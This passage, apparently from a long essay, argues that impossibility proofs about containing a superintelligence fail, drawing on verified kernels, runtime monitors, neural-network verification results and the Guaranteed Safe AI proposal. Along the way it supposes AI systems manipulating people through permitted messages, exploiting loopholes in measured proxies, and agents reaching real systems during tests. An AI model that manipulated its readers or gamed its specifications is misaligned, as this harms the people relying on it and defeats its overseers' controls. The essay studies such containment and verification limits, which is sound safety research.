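A computer running seL4 meets the three parts of Assumption 2, if we allow it unlimited memory as we did for the Python interpreter. It can run any program, it can give that program any input, and the program may contain an operation that would harm people. Heiser reports that seL4 has protected autonomous aircraft for years. In such an aircraft, a harmful operation might overwrite the flight controller's data. We can adapt `halt_harm` to this case:

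```
def halt_overwrite(T, I):
    T(I)                       # run machine T on input I
    overwrite(flight_data)     # write to the flight controller's memory
```

By Theorem 1, no algorithm can determine, for every `T` and `I`, whether this program will try to overwrite the data. The kernel can still protect the data, because any attempt will fail if the program has no capability for the flight controller's memory. The integrity proof establishes this limit on what the program can do without predicting whether it will make an attempt.

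Alfonseca and colleagues overlook this difference because their `Control` function has to return its answer before the program starts. Suppose that `harm_humans()` is the only harmful operation in the language, as it is in their proof. A controller could let every program run and refuse only that operation. It would stop every harmful run before anybody was hurt, without interrupting harmless runs or having to solve the halting problem.

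The impossibility proof uses a system's ability to run arbitrary programs, but verified kernels have this ability too, so it does not by itself make a system unverifiable. Kernels therefore support a stronger reply than CSER's proposal to build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, because a verified kernel can run such subroutines and still keep a guarantee about what they can access.

The same reasoning applies to Franco and Gershenson's relay agent. Nobody can predict for every input whether the agent will start the dangerous program `q`. But if `q` needs to change a file and the agent has no capability for that file, running `q` won't change it.

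A proof about the seL4 kernel leaves the hosted program unverified, so it would not show that an AI running on seL4 was honest or well designed. A defender of the impossibility argument could raise this as an objection, but it better suits arguments about alignment, such as Agarwal's, which concern the AI's own behaviour. Alfonseca and colleagues claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence, and containment is a guarantee about the barrier around a program.

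### Harm through permitted messages

The comparison with kernels is much weaker when a program causes harm by doing something it has permission to do. A kernel can guarantee that an AI that sends scheduling messages to hospital staff never alters a patient's records. But if the AI tells a nurse to give the wrong dose, the kernel will deliver the message, because the AI has permission to send messages to nurses. The kernel can enforce access properties, such as whether a program can write to a file, but whether the program harms humans depends on what people do with its output.

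Taking away the permission would prevent the harm but would also make the AI useless for its job. Alfonseca and colleagues raise this objection to heavy-handed containment. They also cite an experiment by Yudkowsky as evidence that an AI that only answers questions could still manipulate the people who read the answers. They mention Yampolskiy's suggestion to limit its answers to yes or no. That would leave much less room for persuasion, but a wrong "yes" could still be disastrous if the question was whether a reactor was safe to restart.

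A kernel can help by forcing every message through a checkpoint. Klein and colleagues describe a policy under which information may pass from a secret part of the system to a public one only through a third component, which decides what to release. The kernel guarantees that nothing bypasses this component, but somebody still has to write the component and show that it makes good decisions.

If the messages may contain programs that the recipient will run, Theorem 1 applies to the checkpoint again. The checkpoint could block all programs, which would be sound but incomplete, or pass them only to a recipient who runs them under a kernel like seL4. For messages in ordinary language, the difficulty is defining which ones are harmful.

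This is the best objection to using kernels as a model for AI, and it identifies a serious gap in what isolation can achieve. But it doesn't restore the impossibility proof. An AI that couldn't run any programs and could only choose from a hundred fixed sentences could still send the wrong one to a nurse, and an ordinary email server would deliver the same sentence. The problem is specifying what counts as harm, which the impossibility proof assumes has already been done.

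### What a runtime monitor can enforce

The controller that refuses `harm_humans()` is an example of a runtime monitor, which watches a program as it runs and stops it just before it breaks a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules such a monitor could enforce in principle. A rule has to meet three conditions:

- It judges each run on its own, without comparing it to other possible runs.
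- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair the violation.
- Every violation happens after a finite number of steps, so there is a definite moment at which the rule is broken.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, meaning that some specified bad thing never happens. "Never send anything after reading the password file" meets all three conditions. A monitor can enforce it by recording whether the program has read the file and, if it has, stopping the program before it sends anything. This works even though no algorithm can determine in advance which programs would break the rule.

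"Eventually answer every request" fails the third condition because, however long a request has waited, the answer might still come. "Reveal nothing about the password" fails the first because checking it means comparing what the program does with what it would have done if the password had been different. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending anything after reading the file, but this will also stop programs that would have sent only unrelated data. The seL4 developers proved confidentiality in advance for all pairs of runs, so their guarantee doesn't depend on a monitor that observes only one run.

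Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to work, because it must also recognise the forbidden step before the program takes it. "Never harm a human" looks like a safety property, because each injury happens at a definite moment and nothing later undoes it. But the monitor observes the message to the nurse, and the injury happens hours later in another room. To stop the message in time, the monitor would have to predict its effect on the patient. It can instead enforce a substitute rule about things it can observe, such as a ban on messages that mention doses above a listed maximum. It can enforce that rule perfectly, but a dose below the maximum may still harm a patient.

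## Test whether learned code is different

The developers of CompCert and seL4 knew from the start that they would have to prove their code correct, so they chose designs that suited the proof. Developers of a neural network choose its layers but don't write its behaviour line by line. Instead, an automatic training process adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers it multiplies and adds) until its outputs score well on a set of examples. If this difference makes the impossibility proofs apply to AI but not to compilers, the parity argument fails.

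### The argument from training

The argument runs as follows:

1. A trained network is a huge pile of numbers that nobody designed and nobody can read, so for the purposes of proof it is an arbitrary program.
2. By Rice's theorem, no method can establish a semantic property of arbitrary programs.
3. Engineers avoid this problem with ordinary software only by building it for proof from the outset. They don't write a program carelessly and then make it provably correct.
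4. Training takes no account of correctness. It rewards good results on examples, which can't show that a program is right on every input.
5. So nobody can train an AI system first and prove it safe afterwards.

Unlike an appeal to Rice's theorem alone, this argument explains why compilers should be an exception. But "arbitrary" changes meaning between steps 1 and 2. In step 1, it means that nobody planned the program, whereas in Rice's theorem it means that one algorithm has to handle every program. Training produces one particular program with fixed parameters, and Rice's theorem gives no reason to think that a particular program is unverifiable.

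A defender can answer that proving something about one network isn't enough, because developers need a test for whatever network their training produces next, and this looks like the general problem again. But the test can be sound without being complete. Developers would then discard the networks it couldn't settle along with the unsafe ones. Training also doesn't produce every possible program. If the layer arrangement and the number of bits per parameter are fixed, only finitely many networks are possible, and Rice's theorem doesn't cover a finite collection of programs.

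### One pass through a network

Melo and colleagues pointed out that one pass through an ordinary feed-forward network always stops, and that a checker could in principle try every input. Agarwal also accepts that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to today's language models by themselves. In this respect, a network is easier to verify than a typical C program, which might run forever.

Language models are transformers, networks that use a step called attention to combine information from different positions in a text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines whether an algorithm can determine if a given transformer accepts any text, where "accepting" could stand for producing a forbidden output. The question is decidable if texts have a maximum length. It is also decidable for common kinds of transformer that read texts of any length, provided they calculate with a fixed number of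 bits. But it becomes undecidable for some transformers whose precision grows with the length of the text, even very slowly. None of these results depends on whether the transformer was trained.

### What changes when a model runs in a loop

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an ordinary program adds each token to the text and calls the model again. A deterministic model that reads texts of limited length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that the outer program affects what the whole system can compute. Schuurmans connected such a model to an external memory that it could read and write, and the combination simulated a universal machine without any change to the model's parameters.

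The text can serve as the model's memory if it can grow. According to *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), a model that adds exactly one token at each step can simulate only machines whose memory is limited by the length of their input. It must be able to add more than one token per step to simulate every Turing machine.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, proved this for a published model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct. They used a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it looks up a rule for the first two symbols, adds the one or two symbols that the rule specifies to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. One Lag system with 1,857 rules simulates a universal Turing machine. The researchers searched for a prompt that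 would make the model follow all 1,857 rules correctly, with randomness switched off. The outer program is then roughly this:

```
def run(text):
    while not finished(text):
        new = model(prompt, text[:2])   # one or two symbols
        text = text[1:] + new
```

No algorithm can determine, for every starting text, whether `run` will stop. The same is true of a Python interpreter and the scripts it runs.

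Learning isn't responsible for this. Lewandowski and colleagues found that networks with random, untrained parameters could also simulate the universal machine. They trained only a code for translating symbols into the network's inputs and back.

Their result also disproves the claim that nobody can prove anything significant about a finished network. The model has billions of parameters that nobody can read, but 1,857 checks are enough to prove what `run` computes for every starting text, however long. CompCert's simulation proofs also use a finite number of cases to cover infinitely many runs. Their proof depends on human design, because the loop shows the model only two symbols at a time and the researchers chose the prompt to make the property true. It also assumes that the model always returns the same output for the same input.

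The loop and the memory are ordinary code, so developers can limit them with ordinary methods, such as a counter that stops the loop. If developers instead let the model run programs on a computer, a verified kernel can restrict what those programs access.

### Counting the cases in a small network

Verifying a network might still take far longer than verifying ordinary code. The standard result comes from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, who studied networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0. They use this network, with one input and two ReLUs, as an example:

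```
def tiny(x):
    h1 = max(0, x)
    h2 = max(0, -x)
    return h1 - h2
```

Each ReLU is either active (its input is positive) or inactive, which gives four possible patterns:

| `h1` | `h2` | When it happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | `x` is positive | `x` |
| Inactive | Active | `x` is negative | `x` |
| Inactive | Inactive | `x` is 0 | 0 |
| Active | Active | Never | None |

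So `tiny` always returns its input. Within each pattern the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so each pattern is easy to check, but each extra ReLU can double the number of patterns. Katz and colleagues worked on 45 experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

Their algorithm avoids most of these cases by splitting on a ReLU only when necessary. They proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

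Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that shows where the difficulty comes from. Its designer built each network from a logical formula. Part of the network calculates whether the formula is true, and the rest ensures that only inputs of exactly 0 or 1 count, so finding an input that makes the network output 1 solves the formula.

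But ordinary functions can contain the same puzzles:

```
def unlocks(a, b, c):
    return (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)
```

Deciding whether any setting of the switches makes a function like this return True is also NP-complete. With three switches we can try all eight settings, but with 300 there are too many to try. So the NP-completeness of network verification does not distinguish learned code from code that people write.

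### Longer texts and harder problems

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a much worse result for transformers in which each position draws on exactly one other position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which under standard assumptions means that every algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

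In their proof, Bergsträßer and colleagues use small transformers that accept only extremely long texts. In a simple example, the text must list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order. The transformer checks this by comparing each number with the one before it, so an extra digit makes the transformer only slightly bigger but doubles the length of the text. They then arrange such counts in rows and make the transformer compare each entry with its neighbour and with the entry in the same column of the previous row. This is enough to check a Turing machine's entire run. The size of the transformer grows only polynomially with a number *n*, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2^*n*) symbols, which is about 18 billion billion for *n* = 6.

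No deployed model has a context window long enough to read such a text. The theorem covers texts of any length, so it doesn't establish how hard it is to verify a model with a fixed window.

High worst-case complexity doesn't always stop engineers either. In model checking, a tool examines every reachable state of a design to see whether it meets a requirement, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The problem is PSPACE-complete for requirements written in linear temporal logic, a standard notation, but chip designers use model checking routinely. The running time grows exponentially with the length of the requirement, which is usually short. The number of states can also grow very quickly as designers add components, so they often simplify the design before checking it. Short requirements help less with neural networks, because even a one-line requirement can be hard to check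 if the network is large.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites the NP, PSPACE and EXPSPACE results and the undecidability of general program verification as limits on verifying alignment. He accepts that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. The PSPACE and undecidability results are about ordinary systems that engineers already verify, so the list doesn't show that AI is special. To show that AI is harder to verify in practice, we need to look at what the tools can do.

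### What verification tools can prove about networks

Most of the leading tools calculate bounds. Suppose we change the minus sign in the last line of `tiny` to a plus, so that the output is the absolute value of `x`. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when `x` is between −1 and 1. Each ReLU's output is between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove this. The tool can then split the problem at `x` = 0. In each half, one ReLU outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 1, which completes the proof.

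Tools based on this idea have improved considerably. Some of the original checks on the aircraft networks took days or never finished. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds per check, and three tools settled all 186.

In the competition's main track, the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Some benchmarks include false properties on purpose, but the counterexamples still show that a proof can be impossible simply because the program is wrong.

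The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties to be verified concern whether small changes to an image, affecting anything from a single pixel to the whole picture, can alter the network's answer. The main benchmark for vision transformers used networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers had cut the number of layers and attention components because transformers are hard to verify.

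The number of parameters in a network is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. One image-generation benchmark had networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the best tools settled 20 of its 21 cases. The winning tool settled only 38 of 60 cases about six image classifiers, though 36 of the 60 were chosen because a leading tool had needed more than 100 seconds or had run out of time on them.

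A few benchmarks involve language. In one, a small network has to recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the small network receives 30 numbers per sentence. The tool then tries to prove that the network gives the right answer for every input in a box that contains a sentence and various rephrasings of it. The proof doesn't cover the language model or rephrasings that fall outside the box.

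Researchers are also trying to certify complete language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes tests on GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards at 124 million parameters. The method is meant to show that very small changes to the numbers representing a text won't change the model's next token. At one size of change, it certified 20 of 50 samples. But it relies on a safety factor of 2, which the researchers adopted after a smaller factor produced wrong certificates. They found none in 450 checks with the larger factor, which is encouraging evidence but not a proof.

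In practice, verification has achieved much less for learned code than for ordinary code. Engineers have proved that whole compilers and kernels meet detailed specifications, but for neural networks they can usually prove only narrow properties, often only for inputs close to particular examples. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that only a few works address the verification of transformers.

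The tools can be wrong too. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result for the winner and 94 for the fourth-placed tool, including missing or invalid counterexamples. Many tools also treat numbers as exact, although computers round them. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

### Ordinary code that nobody wrote for proof

We can use some existing software to test step 3 of the argument from training, that proofs require a program designed with proof in mind. Device drivers, which let an operating system control hardware such as printers, are a good example because programmers usually wrote them to make the hardware work, without planning for a proof.

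In 2006, Byron Cook and colleagues described Terminator, a Microsoft tool that tries to prove that such code always stops. Consider a loop that sends data to a printer:

```
while remaining > 0:
    remaining = remaining - sent    # sent is at least 1
```

The tool looks for a quantity that shrinks on every pass through the loop but can't shrink forever. Here `remaining` falls by at least 1 each time, and the loop ends when it reaches 0 or less. If the tool can't find such a quantity, it warns that the loop might run forever, which may be a false alarm. Terminator worked on real Windows drivers, even though no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

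Astrée, a tool that Patrick Cousot and colleagues developed, calculates the range of values that each variable in a program might take. In 2003, it proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, was free of certain errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Airbus had not written the software for Astrée, but much of the code came from an automatic generator and followed strict rules that made the analysis much easier. It used no recursion and did not request extra memory while running.

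PyRAT, which came third in the network competition, uses abstract interpretation, a general theory of sound approximation, as does Astrée. The same kind of reasoning therefore works on both learned and human-written code.

Terminator and Astrée prove limited properties, such as that a program stops or doesn't crash. When the Columbia researchers wanted to prove that KVM protects its virtual machines, they first had to move the relevant code into a small core. Step 3 is therefore too strong, because engineers can prove useful facts about software that nobody designed for proof. But it is partly right, because broader guarantees often require them to redesign the software.

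### What training leaves out

Designed software usually has parts with separate jobs. The seL4 developers could prove a property of one function and use that result when verifying the functions that call it. In a trained network, one parameter may affect almost every output, and nobody has written down what each layer must pass to the next. Verification tools usually have to work through the whole network for each new property.

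Designers also know which invariants to prove, because they know why their program works. The 2026 lecture notes describe a hand-designed two-layer transformer that recognises correctly matched brackets. One number records whether closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones, reading from the start, and another records whether the totals match. With this explanation, we can prove that the transformer works on texts of any length. A trained transformer with the same architecture might use the same method, but the proof would be hard to find because someone would first have to discover which of its numbers record these two facts.

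Developers can recover some of this by training networks to be verifiable, which contradicts step 4. Ladner and colleagues include image classifiers trained this way. One gets 84% of test images right, and a tool proved that for 66% its answer is correct and unaffected by changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design has a proof for 35% of images, and it gets only 57% right. A stronger guarantee can therefore greatly reduce accuracy.

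Another benchmark uses networks that define which states of a controlled machine count as safe. The tools must prove or refute that a machine in a safe state always moves to another safe state. This invariant covers every state within fixed limits, not just those near a few examples. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six, but these networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

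Third, training leaves out a specification. Developers train image classifiers on examples because nobody can write a precise definition of a picture of a cat. Verification tools instead check that small changes to a picture don't alter the answer, but a network that labelled every picture "cat" would pass that test. A hand-written cat detector would also lack a precise specification, so learning isn't the cause of the problem. The aircraft networks were learned too, but they had clear requirements about when to warn of a conflict, and researchers could prove that the networks met them.

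### Verified code from an unverified author

A learned system can also write ordinary code, and then the difficulty of verifying that system doesn't carry over to the program. For example, developers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 cases on the main track, and the organisers list no incorrect results for it there. This is only test evidence, because nobody has proved Vibecheck correct. But if it produced a checkable proof with each answer, users wouldn't need to trust either Vibecheck or the model that wrote it.

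Language models can also write the proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies them to proofs about seL4. A proof assistant checks each step the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it. If AI reduces the human work needed to write proofs, engineers may be able to verify programs that would have taken too many years.

People still have to make sure that the specification describes what they want, because a language model could return a useless program with a valid proof that it meets a careless specification. Even with a correct specification, the proof would cover only that program, not the next one the model writes or the advice it gives to a user.

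## Test whether open-ended environments are different

Proofs about compilers and kernels describe what happens inside a computer. An AI agent may also send instructions to hospital staff or place orders in a market, and people care about what happens afterwards. Some critics of verification argue that working in such open-ended environments makes AI different from ordinary software.

"Open-ended" can mean that a system receives unlimited inputs, that nobody has modelled its surroundings, or that nobody can write down its goal. This short program, which controls a pump that gives a patient painkillers, raises all three issues on a small scale:

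```
total = 0
while True:
    dose = next_request()                     # could be any number
    if dose > 0 and total + dose <= LIMIT:    # LIMIT is at least 0
        total = total + dose
        deliver(dose)
```

### Unlimited inputs

Requests to the pump can keep arriving forever, and each can be any number. We can still prove that the program never orders more than `LIMIT` in total. The total starts at 0, and each pass through the loop either leaves it unchanged or raises it to a value that the program has just checked against `LIMIT`. By induction, the total stays within the limit after any number of requests. The proof doesn't depend on predicting the requests, so it holds whether they come from the patient, a confused nurse or an attacker who has read the code.

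The seL4 and CakeML proofs cover unlimited inputs too, and a language model's context window limits it to finitely many texts anyway.

Großmann argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment "across open-ended deployment conditions". His evidence includes worst-case complexity results and Agarwal's argument that finitely many tests can't establish how a system behaves on unlimited inputs. Neither prevents a proof of the pump's limit. But Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and most of his argument is about environments and goals.

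### Bugs at the edge of verified systems

The proof about the pump covers the program only up to the call to `deliver(dose)`. It assumes that the hardware delivers exactly that amount and that nobody restarts the program. A restart would set `total` back to 0 and allow a second full dose.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) investigated how assumptions like these fail in three verified systems of between 20,000 and 54,000 lines each. A distributed system runs on several computers at once, often so that the service survives if one crashes. Two of the systems, IronFleet and Verdi, make a group of computers behave like a single reliable one. The third, Chapar, stores data and guarantees that nobody sees an effect before its cause.

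Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, looking for assumptions that might be false. They also built a tool that imitates the awkward things real networks and disks do, such as delivering a message twice or stopping halfway through saving a file. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
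| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had finished saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool missed the message that the prover had crashed, and reported that incorrect programs were correct |

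One of the Chapar bugs arose because an assumption behind the proof was false in practice. The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the developers sent messages using UDP, which can lose or duplicate them. Suppose a user saved "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". If the network delivered the first message again, the server would overwrite "Request" with "NA".

In another case, the failing code came from functions that Verdi's developers had verified. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof covered what the functions computed but not how much memory they needed.

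The gap in the IronFleet example is in the specification, since the real server did avoid carrying out requests twice. Fonseca and colleagues removed that protection by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't include this protection.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and found no mistakes in the protocols, the rules the computers follow to coordinate. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the bug totals, because the unverified systems had many more features and users.

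None of these failures involved an undecidable problem. The developers had made false assumptions or left out requirements, mostly in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary of the verified part. Fonseca and colleagues could therefore build a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. An AI agent that browses the web, sends emails and runs code has a much larger boundary, with many more assumptions to find and test. In several cases in 2026, AI agents reached real systems during tests, which developers attributed to misconfiguration.

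### Secrets that leak through the processor

Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in hardware. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that affected a large share of the world's processors. Spectre can exploit code as simple as this:

```
if x < len(a):
    y = b[a[x]]
```

Under the programming language's rules, this code never reads past the end of the list `a`. But to save time, the processor predicts the result of the test and continues before the test finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards `y`. By then, it may already have read a secret stored just after `a` and used it to choose an entry of `b` to copy into the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker who measures how long each entry of `b` takes to load can find the one in the cache and work out the secret.

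Meltdown used a similar method to break the memory protection that kernels rely on. On many Intel processors, an ordinary program could briefly use data from the kernel's memory before the processor enforced the rule against reading it, and this left the same kind of trace in the cache.

A proof that the code never reads past the end of `a` is still correct for a processor that doesn't guess. Real processors do guess, and the proof's description of the processor left this out. The seL4 developers had said that their confidentiality proof didn't cover information revealed by timing, so these flaws did not refute it, but users could still have lost secrets. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

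Once engineers know about a flaw, they can account for it in the model, and researchers have since proved some programs secure on models of processors that execute instructions speculatively. But no proof can establish that a model includes everything that matters in the physical world. This limit applies to every program that runs on a real machine, including the software in a pocket calculator.

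### Specifying "does not harm humans"

Source code and machine code both have precise mathematical definitions, so the CompCert developers could state in a few lines that the machine code must behave as the source code does. The requirement that the pump never order more than `LIMIT` is also precise. However, the hospital really wants the pump not to harm the patient. A limit that suits an adult may kill a child, and withholding a painkiller can also do harm.

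Dalrymple and colleagues explain that specifying "never harm a human" for a general-purpose AI would require formal definitions of harm and causation. Researchers have proposed some, but neither is easy to formalise. Suppose we want a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful may depend on the user's health, finances or plans. We could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

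Developers often replace a vague goal with something they can measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once an AI is optimising hard to score well on it. Ordinary software doesn't usually search for loopholes, but optimising compilers do something similar. If C leaves a situation undefined, a compiler may assume that it never happens and delete the programmer's check for it. This follows the specification, but it isn't what the programmer wanted. A more capable system could find many more loopholes of this kind.

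Großmann divides the difficulty into three problems: deciding what an AI should aim for, finding out what humans want and what the AI's actions will cause, and keeping up as the target changes. In his example, an AI helps a drug company improve how a molecule binds to a protein. If a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a similar interaction, the same help could become dangerous. Nobody writing a specification beforehand could have mentioned that pathogen. An ordinary chemistry program could give the same help, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

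He also argues that AI can change the values by which people judge it, for instance by making them more comfortable with machines that act independently. The requirements for payroll software also change when tax laws do, but the software doesn't cause those changes. An AI's influence on those values makes it hard for developers to use one specification indefinitely. They could still prove that the system meets a specification written for a stated period, then revise the specification.

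Großmann himself holds that people should judge alignment against a target set in advance. Otherwise, they could call an AI misaligned because of consequences nobody could have foreseen. Setting the target in advance makes the task more manageable, because a specification doesn't have to anticipate every later event.

Rice's theorem applies only to precisely defined properties, so the difficulty of defining harm can't support the argument from that theorem. A defender who relies on this difficulty is making a different argument, and has to give up Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption of perfect rules against harm.

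Großmann mixes the two arguments when he cites Alfonseca and colleagues as showing that it is undecidable at runtime whether an action will cause harm. Their proof is about predicting harm before a program runs. The difficulty with a runtime monitor is instead that it may not recognise which action will hurt someone.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to deal with surroundings and goals directly. A system in their Guaranteed Safe AI framework has three parts besides the AI:

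- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. With one, it can check outcomes. For the pump, a world model might describe how quickly the body removes the drug, and the specification might set a maximum concentration in the blood. The AI and the world model then form one larger program:

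```
def outcomes(ai, world, steps):
    state = world.start
    history = [state]
    for i in range(steps):
        state = world.next(state, ai(state))
        history.append(state)
    return history
```

Adding an environment makes the program bigger, but it is still a specific program, so Rice's theorem doesn't show that a particular AI in a particular world model is unverifiable.

The world model doesn't have to predict everything. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check all of them. The seL4 developers dealt with user programs in the same way. A larger set makes the model more trustworthy but the guarantee harder to prove, because the AI must be safe even if people do the worst thing in the set.

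The most obvious objection they face is that the world is too complex to model accurately. One of their three replies is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a million, that is about 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million. Großmann similarly points out that even very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. The formula also needs a value for ε, and finding a trustworthy one for human society could be as hard as building the model.

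A less convincing reply is that an AI can't be very dangerous unless it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate world models are possible. To steal money, an AI needs an accurate model of banks, but a proof that it is harmless has to cover every kind of damage it might do, including by accident. And an accurate model inside the AI wouldn't help a verifier if nobody could read it.

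Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is also a parity argument, and a good answer to anyone who thinks testing avoids such assumptions, but it doesn't make the assumptions true.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem. Developers have to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, instead of showing that the AI is safe. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, working out directly what might go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, software would struggle to obtain accurate enough data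 about the world. He notes that engineers who build ordinary software have understood such limits for decades, and he is very sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's co-authors, identifies these two critiques as the most substantive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research areas but concedes that world models with formal guarantees are "challenging to construct".

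How much this matters depends on the task. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI that translates programs from one language to another, where the specification is mostly that both programs do the same thing, as for a compiler. They also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. At the other extreme, a household robot's specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which repeats the phrase that needed a definition.

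Systems such as self-driving cars fall between these. Nobody can write a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like, but engineers can specify that the car must not hit anything. A monitor can also switch to a simpler backup system when conditions no longer match the world model. The guarantee then depends on whether the sensors detect the pedestrian.

Proofs about separate systems may not carry over to the whole they form. Großmann argues that aligned AI agents can form a group that behaves badly, so alignment has to be established separately for the group and for the society around it. But ordinary programs that are each correct can also fail together. Two programs that obey a rule to answer every message will never send anything if each waits for the other to send the first one. Verification engineers deal with this by specifying how the two programs should behave together and proving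 that they do, but nobody has such a specification for a whole society.

### Landry's case against control

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, argues that controlling a general AI is impossible even in principle. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, from March 2023, he explains Rice's theorem by imagining a message from aliens that might work like a computer virus. People would want to know whether the message was safe before reading it. Landry treats it as a program and concludes that no algorithm can determine whether it is safe. He applies the same reasoning to AI, and agrees with the host that the theorem rules out an algorithm for checking whether an AI is aligned with humanity.

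The alien message fits Rice's theorem well because its recipients can't choose what arrives, so a perfect checker would have to be right about any possible message. AI developers, however, can choose which systems to build and reject any that they can't verify. Even the recipients of the message could reject it unless it came with a proof they could check.

He describes Rice's theorem as one of several barriers. He argues that to keep an AI safe, people must know its inputs, model what happens inside it, predict its outputs, compare them with a standard of safety and prevent unsafe actions. He says that none of these is always possible, in some cases because of physical limits such as quantum uncertainty.

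Most of the same barriers apply to the pump. Nobody can predict its requests or measure the patient's condition perfectly, yet its program keeps the total within the limit. Engineers rarely need perfect control, only enough for a particular purpose. Some of Landry's supporters accept this and ask whether people can have as much control over a general AI as they need. That is a better question, but Rice's theorem doesn't measure how much control people can have or how much they need.

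Landry also claims that a general AI is certain to work against human interests. If so, nobody could prove it safe, because it would be unsafe. His supporters argue that machines able to maintain and reproduce themselves would gradually change the planet to suit their hardware, which tolerates conditions that would kill people. This is a prediction about engineering and natural selection, so it would need evidence from those fields.

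### One AI in every possible world

Some defenders of the impossibility argument agree that developers need to verify only the AI they build. But they argue that this AI must still act safely in every state of the world, which they consider just as hopeless to verify. Even if every situation has a safe action, there may be no single program that can always choose it.

Computability does matter here. An environment could present a program and an input in each situation, where the only safe action is to state correctly whether the program will stop. In each situation, one of the two answers is right, but no AI can give the right answer every time. This proves that no perfectly safe AI exists for that environment.

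But no ordinary program could do the job either. The difficulty also disappears if the specification allows the answer "don't know", just as a verified compiler may reject a program it can't handle. Declining to answer isn't always safe, since an autopilot can't stop flying mid-flight. Even so, anyone defending the argument would have to show that flying safely sometimes requires the answer to an undecidable question, and autopilots have worked without such an answer.

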